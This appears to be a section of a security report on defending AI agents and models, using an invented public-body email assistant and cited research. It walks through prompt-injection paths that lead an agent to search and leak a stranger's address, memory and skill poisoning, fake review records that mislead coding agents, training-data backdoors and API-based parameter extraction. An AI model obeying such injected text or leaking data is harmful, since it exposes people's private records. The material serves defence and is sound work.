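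The fall from 6 to 3 comes from a scenario with no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a database command that leaves out the word "unpaid" and cancels the paid bookings too, and the payment software then tries to refund them. The faulty command would fail if the agent used a read-only role, which is a database account that can look up records but not change them. A correct command would fail too, so the developer would have to cancel the unpaid bookings some other way. The role would not stop the leak in the first scenario, which only requires reading. The role would block changes only if the agent could not use the production database credentials that the developer keeps in its workspace.

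### Would another analyst reach the same scores?

Van hamme and colleagues based their ratings on expert judgement, without attacking the system or counting its errors. They tried to constrain that judgement by using coarse scales and showing the rating for every vector. In the NIST guide, likelihood is a score that assessors assign from "available evidence, experience, and expert judgment", not a statistical probability, according to a footnote quoted in FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30*. A fall from 6 to 3 therefore doesn't mean that the risk halved.

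The scores also depend on two choices by Van hamme and colleagues. First, they rate the impact of accidental damage to the database as Moderate but score the scenario as High, because they use the worst rating across all threat sources. With the accidental rating, the risk would fall from Moderate (4) to Low (2). Second, they treat the chance of a model error as the upper limit on the likelihood of an accident. Under the table they use for attackers, the same Moderate and High judgements would combine to High, and the starting risk would be 9. The read-only role lowers the score in every version, so the finding that it reduces risk is more reliable than the exact scores.

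*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) gives some evidence that analysts can agree on ratings. Eight people applied one analyst's scoring scheme to threats against a payment protocol for agents, and their answers matched the analyst's severity bands in 111 of 120 ratings. However, the researchers had fixed the list of threats and the system's design in advance, so the participants did not have to find the threats themselves.

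How well a method finds threats seems to depend on who uses it. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared two ways of applying STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat to ordinary software. In the original experiment, teams that worked through a diagram element by element were more productive and more precise than teams that worked through the interactions between elements. In the replication, with a different group of students, the teams that worked through interactions did better on both measures.

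Others have also modelled OpenClaw, which allows a rough comparison. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, which its community maintains, and Huang (2026), in *OpenClaw Threat Model*, both rate prompt injection Critical, their highest rating. That fits the High likelihood in MATRA. But the community assumes that the sandbox is on by default, whereas Van hamme and colleagues assume that it is off. The community's ratings also aren't fully consistent, because one threat is rated Critical and another only High when both have medium likelihood and critical impact. Its model covers only adversarial threats, so it excludes the accidental cancellation of paid bookings. Another analyst given the same attack tree would probably score it similarly, but might not have produced that tree independently.

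### The email assistant's map

The same steps produce a small map of the invented email assistant.

| Source | Trust | Data within reach | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails from the public | None: anyone can send one | All 12,000 case files | Search files, open links, send a reply |
| Linked web pages | None: the site's owner can change them at any time | All 12,000 case files | Search files, open links, send a reply |
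| Old letters in case files | Low: staff filed them, but outsiders wrote them | All 12,000 case files | Search files, open links, send a reply |
| Caseworkers' notes | Fairly high: only staff can write them | All 12,000 case files | Search files, open links, send a reply |
| The public body's instructions to the model | High: a few named people can edit them | All 12,000 case files | Search files, open links, send a reply |

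Trust varies from row to row, but the last two columns never change. The assistant has one set of permissions and uses it whatever it is reading. The path from a stranger's email to the files and out again has four steps:

1. The man's email about his parking permit crosses the trust boundary into the model's input.
2. The model obeys the added paragraph and searches for his former wife. The search tool runs with the assistant's access, which covers every file.
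3. Her file enters the model's input next to his email.
4. The model writes her address into its reply, or into a web address that it then opens.

None of these steps depends on who the man is. One email might extract only a few files, but he can choose which ones and write again. Blocking web links would not lower the MATRA score, because the reply is an equally easy way to get files out. A list of approved recipients helped in the OpenClaw case, but it would be of little use in a service meant to answer strangers. The search in step 2 is the most promising place on this map to stop the attack.

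### Paths that analysts miss

Text can stay in a system long after it arrives. If a caseworker files the man's email, the assistant may find it months later while answering somebody else, and by then it looks like an internal record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an injection affects a single session in a system without memory but can persist in an agent with memory. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored web pages, users' commands and the output of add-ons in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry dates. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that one malicious web page could plant instructions in the agent's future system prompts, the standing instructions it starts from, letting an attacker keep sending it commands. Analysts can find such paths by giving each data store the trust level of the least trusted source that can write to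 it.

Messages between agents can hide their origin in a similar way. Suppose the public body adds a second agent that books appointments at the email assistant's request. The diagram would show those requests coming from inside the organisation, although a stranger may have dictated them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) treats trust between agents as a separate layer because nothing equivalent exists when a single agent calls a tool. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) demonstrated attacks between agents and suggested that existing safety training mainly prepares models for requests from people, not from other models. Van hamme and colleagues have demonstrated MATRA only on a single agent, and expect that it may need extending to trace attacks between agents.

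When a supplier replaces a model with a new version, the system diagram stays the same, even if the new version follows hidden instructions more readily. Add-ons carry the same risk. Researchers demonstrated this with a poisoned skill for OpenClaw, which contained a hidden prompt that could make the agent run code of their choosing. According to MITRE, they exploited flaws in the download site to make the skill appear trustworthy, and it then reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. OpenClaw acknowledges that nothing isolates an installed skill from the agent's own privileges, and still lists signed updates and fixed versions among its recommendations.

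New connections also appear after the review. Some are accidental. A security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the public internet, an entry point that a map of the intended design would not show. Connections added deliberately can each create several new paths, because any source may be able to trigger any action. The email assistant's three least trusted sources and three actions make nine pairs to check. If the public body adds text messages as a source and refunds as an action, there are 16. Permissions can also change during a task, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that agent software rarely checks them again before acting. The NIST guide, as outlined in ICANN's *NIST SP800-30 Risk Assessment Methodology*, calls for an updated assessment when information systems or business processes change. For the email assistant, that means updating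 the map before the refund tool goes live.

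## How can the model, its data and its interface be less exposed?

Designers can remove some attack paths before the system goes live by leaving out parts that its task doesn't need. They can also control who contributes to the training data and limit what the model reveals to the people who query it. These measures may not make the model harder to fool, but they reduce the number of people who can try and the information they have to work with.

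### Is a learned model needed?

Under Principle 2 of ETSI's standard, anyone deciding whether to create an AI system has to document the problem they want to solve, the security risks and the planned mitigations (provision 5.1.2-1). Writing the problem down may show them that ordinary code would solve it.

In the invented example, suppose half of the public body's email is about opening hours, forms and fees. A web page with a menu could answer those questions from fixed text, and no choice of words would manipulate it. If the body wants people to keep writing in their own words, it could use a narrower model to sort each email into one of 20 categories, and ordinary code to send the standard reply for that category. An attacker could still trick the classifier, but the worst result would be the wrong standard reply. The classifier can't write out anybody's address, but it also can't answer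 questions about particular cases, so staff would have to handle those emails.

NCSC advises developers to start with simple, interpretable techniques and to use a neural network only if the task requires one. A decision tree is a series of tests that a person can read, so its developer can better predict how it will treat an unusual input. A model with more capacity than its training data justifies is more likely to memorise that data, which an attacker may then extract. It may also behave unreliably on inputs unlike its training data, and it gives attackers more room to hide malware among its parameters. Developers can shrink a trained network by removing unnecessary parameters (pruning), but this can reduce performance, and most research on pruning is academic.

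An attacker gains less by fooling a narrow model, but narrow models are not necessarily harder to fool. The ordinary image classifier on RobustBench does only one job, and its robust accuracy was 0%.

Under Principle 3 of ETSI's standard, Provision 5.1.3-1.2 requires that developers "shall manage the security risks associated with AI models that provide superfluous functionalities", where more functionality means more risk. The example is a model that handles several modalities, such as text and images, in a system that uses only one. Developers don't have to remove the unneeded function, so one who left image processing on and monitored it could argue that this was enough. The provision applies only to developers, although the operator often knows better which functions the service needs.

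Where possible, removing an exposed feature is more reliable than monitoring it. An operator who rents a model usually can't remove its ability to read images, but ordinary code can strip images from emails before the model receives them, so an attacker can't hide instructions in a scanned letter. People who send photographs of their documents would need another way to submit them.

The public body could also remove the assistant's ability to open web links. This would eliminate linked pages as an untrusted source and link-opening as an action, reducing the number of pairs of untrusted source and action from nine to four. The man asking for his former wife's address could still get it in the reply, so preventing this requires limiting the assistant's permissions.

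### Where the data and the model file come from

NCSC recommends using untrusted training data only as a last resort, because researchers have tested methods for finding poisoned examples mainly in academic settings. It also advises developers to vet labellers according to the harm that false labels could do. If vetting isn't feasible, they can split the dataset so that no labeller can access all of it.

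Provenance checks establish where data or a model came from and whether anyone has changed it since. For public training data, ETSI recommends recording at least the source, such as the web address of each page, and the date and time of collection. A developer who later hears of a poisoned website can then check whether the training set includes it. The date matters because the page may have been clean at other times. The record doesn't keep poisoned pages out, and ETSI expects developers to discover most poisoning after training, if at all.

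Developers who share model components must publish cryptographic hashes for them. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. A recipient can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one to detect whether somebody swapped or altered the file after publication. The check can't show that the original was clean, and it fails if an attacker who controls the download page replaces both the file and the hash. A digital signature gives better protection because forging one requires the publisher's private key.

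Continual learning reopens the training set after deployment. NCSC uses the term for any arrangement in which data from live use affects the model's behaviour, and acknowledges that it helps the model keep up with changing conditions and makes attackers contend with a model that keeps changing. Developers can keep much of the benefit by checking each update before it reaches the live model. They filter the new data, train a copy in an isolated environment, and compare it with the current version. If the two differ by more than a set amount, a person investigates before release. Developers also keep the old version so that they can return to it.

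For the aerial classifier, a person should label a sample of the new images at the checkpoint, so that the classifier's own mistakes don't all pass into the next training set. Checking takes time, so the classifier would learn to recognise new types of vehicle more slowly.

An attacker can also exploit the model file itself, without touching the model's behaviour. Many developers have saved models with pickle, Python's standard format for storing objects. A pickle file can contain instructions that Python runs when it loads the file, so opening a malicious one may give an attacker control of the computer before the model has processed any input. NCSC suggests scanning such files but warns that scanning tools remain imperfect. Formats such as safetensors are safer because they store the parameters and a description of their layout, but no executable code. Either format can still carry a backdoor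 in the parameters. ETSI requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, but those tests may not include the backdoor's trigger.

### How many documents does a backdoor need?

Developers of large language models collect much of their training text from the public web, so they can't vet every author. Many assumed that the volume of text offered some protection. Earlier research had tested attackers who controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that share is an enormous amount of text.

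Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the share or the number of poisoned documents mattered. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more data, at about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smallest sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

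Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The aim was to train the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 planted documents, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. If the attack had required 0.1% of those tokens, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

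In smaller experiments on other behaviours, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data. In one, the trigger made an existing model switch from English to German. In another, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

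The figure of 250 applies only to the gibberish attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this figure doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data, which is a more complex behaviour in a much larger model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive the safety training that developers normally add, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

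The study still gives reason to doubt that a huge dataset dilutes poison to a safe level. A developer who accepts data because 99.9% of it comes from reputable sources is relying on the wrong measure. More data can even increase exposure, since it usually comes from more websites where an attacker can plant text.

The public body in the invented example can't inspect the data behind a model it rents, but it can control any fine-tuning. If the supplier fine-tuned the model on the archive of past emails, anyone who had written in could have contributed to the training set, and the model might memorise personal details. Keeping the case files outside the model and looking them up when needed lets ordinary code check who may see each one.

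### What the interface reveals

An attacker who can only query a model learns from its answers. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "truck" with 93% confidence. The attacker changes a few pixels and the confidence falls to 91%, so they keep that change and try another. If the classifier returned only the word "truck", most small changes would leave the answer unchanged, and the search would take longer. Detailed error messages also help attackers. Someone who sees "Blocked: phrase 14 on the forbidden list" knows exactly what to reword.

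NCSC recommends giving each class of user only the detail they need. A member of the public might see only the label, an analyst a rounded score or a chart, and an engineer the raw values. These limits make attacks harder but do not prevent them all, because some techniques need only the final answer.

Limiting the number of queries helps because many attacks depend on repeated queries. ETSI requires developers who offer an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs use the model, to apply controls against attacks through it. ETSI gives rate limits as an example. An attacker may get around a rate limit by opening several accounts.

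### Stealing one layer of a production model

A model's interface can reveal too much about it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered exact information about OpenAI's commercial models through the ordinary API, with the company's permission.

The attack works because of how a language model produces its output. The model condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, g. Its last layer, a matrix W, turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

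scores = W × g

The number h, called the hidden dimension, indicates roughly the size of the whole model. It is typically a few thousand, whereas a vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens. Each list of scores is therefore computed from a much shorter list of numbers, which limits how much the lists of scores can vary. Once an attacker has collected h independent lists of scores, every further list is a combination of those, so counting the independent lists reveals h. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on an open model with a known hidden dimension of 2,048, the count stopped growing at almost exactly that number. Further calculation on the same lists gives W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

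OpenAI's API did not return all the scores. It returned log-probabilities, which are scores shifted by an amount that is the same for every token in one answer, and only for the five likeliest tokens. But customers could also use a setting called logit bias to raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. By adding a large bias B to four tokens, the attackers pushed them into the top five beside a reference token R. Subtracting one log-probability (y) from another cancelled the shared shift and gave the difference between the original scores (z):

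zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Repeating this four tokens at a time produced the full list for one prompt. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that would take 25,000 queries, although Carlini and colleagues found ways to reduce that number.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension recovered | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
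| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Correct, but withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Correct, but withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed the dimensions. Carlini and colleagues recovered only one layer, saw no obvious way to reach the next, and knew of no immediate practical use for the layer they had. The case matters because two features that each looked harmless revealed parameters when combined.

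OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. Carlini and colleagues had described several possible defences, most of which would make the APIs less useful to customers. Removing logit bias would stop the attack, but developers use the setting to keep a model's output within a required form. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve only some of those uses. Adding noise to the scores would make them less accurate for everyone. Forbidding customers to combine logit bias with log-probabilities would make the attack about ten times more expensive, but an attacker could still work out the scores by adjusting the bias until the model's chosen token changes.

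In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported that from 3 March the logit bias setting still influenced which token the model chose but no longer altered the returned log-probabilities. That user had been raising the scores of a few possible answers so that the API would report the probability of each, and asked for another way to do it. Participants in a second thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dated the change to about 4 March 2024 and linked it to the extraction research. These are customers' accounts, but they are consistent with the defence, which stops an attacker from pushing chosen tokens into the reported list. OpenAI's help pages still describe logit bias as a way to steer output, so customers kept its main function.

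Common APIs still return some probabilities, typically up to 20 per token according to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026). These help users judge how confident a model is. Fuller scores could also help customers detect unannounced changes to a model, so restricting them makes independent checks harder.

### Copying behaviour through text alone

An attacker needs only a model's written answers, not its output probabilities, to train an imitation of it. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six such attacks and ten defences under matched conditions, using openly available models as the targets.

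Some defences against model copying look for suspicious patterns in the queries. Others alter the model's answers to make them less useful for training a copy, or to leave a detectable signal in a model trained on them. One tests whether a finished model was derived from the original. A detectable signal may help an owner prove copying, but it doesn't necessarily make the copy worse. Liu and colleagues found that how well the defences worked varied by attack, and that an attacker who rewrote the answers to weaken the signal could also end up with a poorer copy.

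Rate limits are a weak defence here. Carlini and colleagues needed up to 2 million queries to find ada's hidden dimension, but the copying experiments used only 100 to 10,000, a volume many business customers send for ordinary reasons. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) observes that each query can look normal, so an operator has to look for patterns in traffic over time. Operators who publish a useful model should therefore expect that someone can imitate part of what it does.

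### Classifiers that read sensors

The operator of a sensor-based classifier can restrict its digital inputs but not the scene in front of it. The aerial classifier's software could accept images only from the aircraft's own camera, over an authenticated connection and in one format. An attacker then can't upload a picture with precisely altered pixels and has to change something on the ground, where they can't control the light or the viewing angle. NCSC adds that compressing an image can sometimes defeat an attack that relies on tiny changes. A large painted pattern would probably survive compression.

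Plausibility rules are checks of the model's output, written in ordinary code. A program can use the aircraft's height and the camera's lens to calculate the length of an object on the ground, and reject a "truck" that is two metres long. It can also flag a vehicle that appears to move five kilometres in a minute. These rules work best against decoys and less well against concealment, because a program can't measure an object the classifier didn't detect. But it can still raise an alarm when a vehicle that appeared in ten successive images is missing from the next.

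Sensor fusion combines evidence from different kinds of sensor. A thermal camera might detect the warm engine of a truck under a painted tarpaulin. Suppose each sensor misses a disguised truck 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, both sensors will miss it only 1% of the time. But if the same disguise defeats both, they could both miss it up to 10% of the time, which is no better than using one sensor.

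An attacker facing a system that combines sensors will look for a disguise that fools all of them. Cao, Wang and colleagues demonstrated one against self-driving software in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021). Lidar measures distance with laser light, so paint that confuses a camera may not affect it. The researchers instead altered an object's shape, which changes both the camera's picture and the laser measurements. They found shapes that software combining the two sensors failed to detect, and confirmed the effect with 3D-printed objects.

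The rule for combining sensors also affects which attacks are easier. If the system reports a truck when either sensor detects one, an adversary has to fool both to hide a real truck, but only one to plant a decoy. Requiring both sensors to agree reverses this. The operator has to decide whether missing a real truck or reporting a decoy would do more harm.

### Should designers keep the details secret?

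NCSC advises organisations to minimise an adversary's knowledge. Attackers often begin with research, and if a company announces which open model it adapted, they can develop an attack on the public model that may also work on the adapted one. NCSC suggests that staff check marketing material, privacy policies and research papers for such details before release. It also accepts that sharing designs and findings can benefit everyone who builds such systems, and doesn't recommend complete silence.

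Security engineers have long distrusted secrecy as a defence. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Experience with AI systems gives that distrust some support. Attackers who knew nothing about the design of the MELON defence still beat it most of the time. OpenAI kept the sizes of its models secret, but researchers worked out the size of one for a dollar. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered the hidden reasoning of models from three major providers, which had concealed it partly to prevent copying.

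The owner of a cipher can publish its design because the key is small and easy to replace, but a trained model has no such key. If the model's details help attackers find inputs that fool it, the owner may have to retrain it, and the new version may share the weakness. Withholding those details can therefore be worthwhile even if it only delays an attacker.

Secrecy does more damage when it keeps out people who look for weaknesses in good faith. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs because researchers had shown them the attack. Panfilov and colleagues could no longer reproduce their own attack after they reported it to the providers. Another team independently found the weakness that Carlini and colleagues exploited, so a malicious attacker might well have found it too. Companies may also have commercial reasons for secrecy, and OpenAI cited competition as well as safety when it withheld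 the details of GPT-4.

Organisations can give testers information they withhold from the public. ETSI recommends independent security testers, who can work under a confidentiality agreement. Some audits may need little disclosure. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes tests for unfair treatment of different groups, designed so that reconstructing the model from its answers is computationally hard under standard assumptions. Testers looking for security weaknesses will often need more access.

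In the invented email assistant example, the public body could tell residents that an AI system answers their messages but keep the model's version and filter settings private. Its testers should know both, and should assume that the man writing about his parking permit does too, because he may be able to work out enough from the replies.

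## How can a manipulated model be kept from doing harm?

Any language model may sometimes obey an attacker, so designers also have to limit what it can do when that happens. David C recommends that while a model is processing someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. He credits this rule to an online discussion between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security. In the invented example of the public body's email assistant, members of the public can't search the case files, so the assistant shouldn't be able to either while it is reading their emails.

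Under this rule, an attacker gains nothing by taking control of the model, because the model can't do anything for them that they couldn't already do. If a system doesn't follow the rule, David C advises its designers to assume the worst case, that the attacker can use the model's tools directly.

The rule works only if it is enforced by deterministic controls, which are safeguards in ordinary code that give the same result whatever the model outputs. For example, a search tool can check whose file it is about to open. An instruction telling the model to respect privacy is not a deterministic control, because an attacker's text may override it.

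### Permissions, sandboxes and network limits

To apply least privilege to an agent, designers decide which tools it gets, which records each tool can reach, and whether the tool can change them or only read them. In the OpenClaw case, a read-only database account protected the booking records from a faulty command but did nothing to stop a leak. Permissions can also vary by task. An agent that mostly answers questions and occasionally issues refunds needs the refund tool only while handling a refund.

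A sandbox limits the damage that an agent's commands can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that answers business questions by writing programs to analyse a company's databases. If the programs run in a sandbox with only the connections they need, a manipulated agent can't use them to alter live systems or send data to an outside server, and the user loses no function. But the answers and charts still have to leave the sandbox, and an attacker may be able to get confidential data out with them.

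Outbound network limits restrict where an agent can send data. Attackers can get data out through messages, web addresses, images and links that the agent gives the user to click. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls the ways to do this almost limitless. Operators therefore do better to allow only the destinations that the task needs than to block only known malicious ones.

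Permissions matter for classifiers too. If the aerial classifier only labels pictures for an analyst, an adversary with a painted tarpaulin can cause a wrong label, but if its labels also steer the aircraft automatically, the same adversary can influence where the aircraft flies.

### Human approval

Another common safeguard is to make a person confirm an action before the agent carries it out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend this for sensitive actions in every agent, but they also describe how it can fail. An assistant that organises files might ask the user to approve many commands that only an expert could understand, and an attacker could make a harmful command look routine. Approving an email is easier on a desktop computer than through a voice interface. Even a careful user may miss data hidden in invisible characters.

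If designers exempt actions that look safe, such as sending internal email, an attacker could use the agent to tell a colleague to ignore a security alert, even though no data would leave the organisation.

An attacker can also mislead the person who approves the action. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The attacker proposes a malicious change to a software project and includes in its description a fake record of the agent inspecting the code and finding it harmless. When a user asks the agent to review the change, the agent mistakes the fake record for its own work and proposes to accept the change. All three agents asked the user for approval first, but the reasoning they displayed was based on the fake record. A user could have caught the attack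 by checking the code independently, but would then have done the review that the agent was supposed to do.

Choi and colleagues also tested a model that checks an agent's actions and refers suspicious ones to a person. It referred 14 of their 108 attacks and gave the real cause for only one of them. People who approve actions therefore need to see the action itself, such as an email's full text and recipient, and facts about it from ordinary code, as well as the model's explanation.

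### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Permissions that look safe separately can be dangerous together. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for agents that an outsider could use to steal data. An agent fails the test if it has all three of these capabilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally.

An attacker needs three things to steal data through an agent: private data the agent can read, untrusted content that can carry the attacker's instructions, and external communication that can send the data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. Willison's example of an agent tool with all three is a connector for GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. It could read comments that anyone can post, open private code, and publish that code in a proposed change. Users can also bring all three together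 by accident when they combine tools from different suppliers.

Willison's examples include EchoLeak, an exploit reported in 2025 against Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work. According to Willison, vendors promptly fixed almost all such weaknesses, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. An effective limit on outbound data would have stopped EchoLeak in the same way, even if Copilot had still followed the attacker's instructions. Cutting off access to private data or untrusted content would also have stopped it, but an office assistant that can't read its user's documents or incoming messages is of little use.

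Meta adapted the trifecta into its "Agents Rule of Two". Under this rule, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things within a session: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. Including state changes makes the rule broader than Willison's test, since it also covers an agent that could delete records but not send them anywhere. If a task requires all three, the agent should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

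The email assistant fails both tests because it reads strangers' messages, searches private files and sends replies without review.

Passing either test doesn't make an agent harmless. An agent that reads strangers' text and sends messages could still send fraudulent ones in its operator's name, even if it has no access to private data. Meta presents its rule only as a way to avoid the most severe consequences. The limit to one session also leaves a gap if the agent has memory, because the agent may save an attacker's text in one session and read it in another where it has different permissions.

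### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They propose six designs for more restricted agents, based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

1. **Action-selector.** The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A customer service agent might fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct them to the password page. Nothing in the fetched data can manipulate the model, because the model doesn't read it. The agent also can't summarise that data or handle a request that its developers did not foresee.
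2. **Plan-then-execute.** The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then send one email to the boss. A malicious calendar entry can change the text of that email but can't add another tool call. The agent loses the ability to choose its next step according to what it finds.
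3. **Map-reduce.** A separate copy of the model reads each document, without access to any harmful tools, and returns a narrow answer, such as whether the document is an invoice. A further step combines the answers. A malicious document can pass itself off as an invoice but can't affect how the agent treats the others. This works only for tasks that designers can split into separate documents and narrow answers.
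4. **Dual LLM.** A privileged model plans the work and uses tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's answer under a name, and the privileged model can pass that name to a tool without seeing the contents. It therefore can't change its plan in response to them.
5. **Code-then-execute.** The privileged model writes a complete program, which can call tools and quarantined models, and ordinary code runs it. A program can express more complicated plans, such as emailing everyone on a list of unknown length. But the model has to provide for every case before it sees the data, and an attacker can still alter the text that passes through the program.
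6. **Context-minimisation.** The system deletes the user's message from the model's input once the model has turned it into an action, such as a database query. Suppose a customer asks for a quote on a car and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount. The query retrieves the current offers, and the model writes its reply without seeing the customer's message again. It also can't respond to any legitimate detail that the query left out.

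An attacker may still do harm through the steps a plan allows. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file assistant that commits to using only two commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. A hidden instruction could make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

Plan-then-execute, dual LLM and code-then-execute also require the person giving the instructions to be trustworthy. That is a reasonable assumption for an assistant that manages its own user's mailbox, since users have little reason to attack themselves. The public body's assistant takes requests from strangers, so a plan based on the man's email about his parking permit could already include a search for his former wife. For a customer service agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest checking the customer's identity and blocking access to everyone else's data for the whole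 session, which puts David C's rule into practice.

### CaMeL

In 2025, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich developed code-then-execute into a working system called CaMeL. It adds labels that record where data came from and who may read it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares CaMeL with several similar systems.

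Suppose a caseworker has an assistant for her own mailbox, and asks it to send the notes of Monday's case meeting to the address in Priya's latest email. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

1. **Trusted planner.** A privileged model sees the caseworker's request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds Priya's latest email, extracts an address from it, fetches the notes and sends them to that address.
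2. **Quarantined reader.** A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address. If an attacker has hidden text in the email, this model may return the attacker's address instead, but it can't add a step to the program.
3. **Data labels.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels each value with its source and its permitted readers. Here it labels the address as coming from an email and the notes as readable only by staff. Anything the program derives from a value inherits its label.
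4. **Policy check.** Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with rules that the operator has set. The attacker's address does not belong to a member of staff, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the caseworker to confirm it.

The labels and the policy check stop this attack. With only the first two steps, the system would have sent the notes to the attacker, because the planner never has access to the address the reader returned.

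Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack covered by its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens, so it costs more to run.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a related system from Microsoft. FIDES also uses labels and policy checks, but its planner chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first.

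FIDES gives each item of data an integrity label, which records whether an attacker could have written it, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. If the agent combines two items, the result is untrusted if either item is. Only people who may read both items may read the result:

readers(x and y combined) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

For example, if Ann, Ben and Cal may read one document and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both. Ordinary code then applies two main policies. The agent can take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. It can send data only if every recipient is a permitted reader.

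If the planner reads one untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards is labelled untrusted too, and the policies block most of its useful actions. FIDES therefore replaces untrusted items with names, as in the dual LLM pattern, but leaves trusted items visible to the planner.

The planner can also ask a quarantined model a question with a restricted answer. Suppose a user asks the agent to check their email for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planner asks whether there is a request and sees only "yes" or "no". If the answer is "yes", it passes the details to the calendar without reading them. An attacker could make the agent add a false meeting, but could hardly fit a new instruction into a one-word answer. The operator's policy has to permit this exception, because untrusted text has influenced the action.

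### Results on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo benchmark has 97 user tasks in four simulated environments: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. Attackers place text in the data that an AI agent reads, and the benchmark records whether they achieve their goal and whether the agent completes the user's task.

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o without policy checks. With policy checks, they counted none against either the ordinary agent or FIDES, so the checks alone provided the security. FIDES's method of hiding data lets the agent complete more tasks under those checks, as the table shows. The averages weight each environment equally.

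| Agent (GPT-4o, not under attack) | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 42% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 50% |

FIDES recovered only a small part of the performance lost to the checks. Some of its failures occurred because GPT-4o confused the names of hidden items or made unnecessary tool calls. With o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

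FIDES fails other tasks by design. In several banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks the resulting payment because it can't distinguish a genuine bill from an attacker's. In more than 40% of tasks in the banking and Slack environments, the right action depends on what the agent reads.

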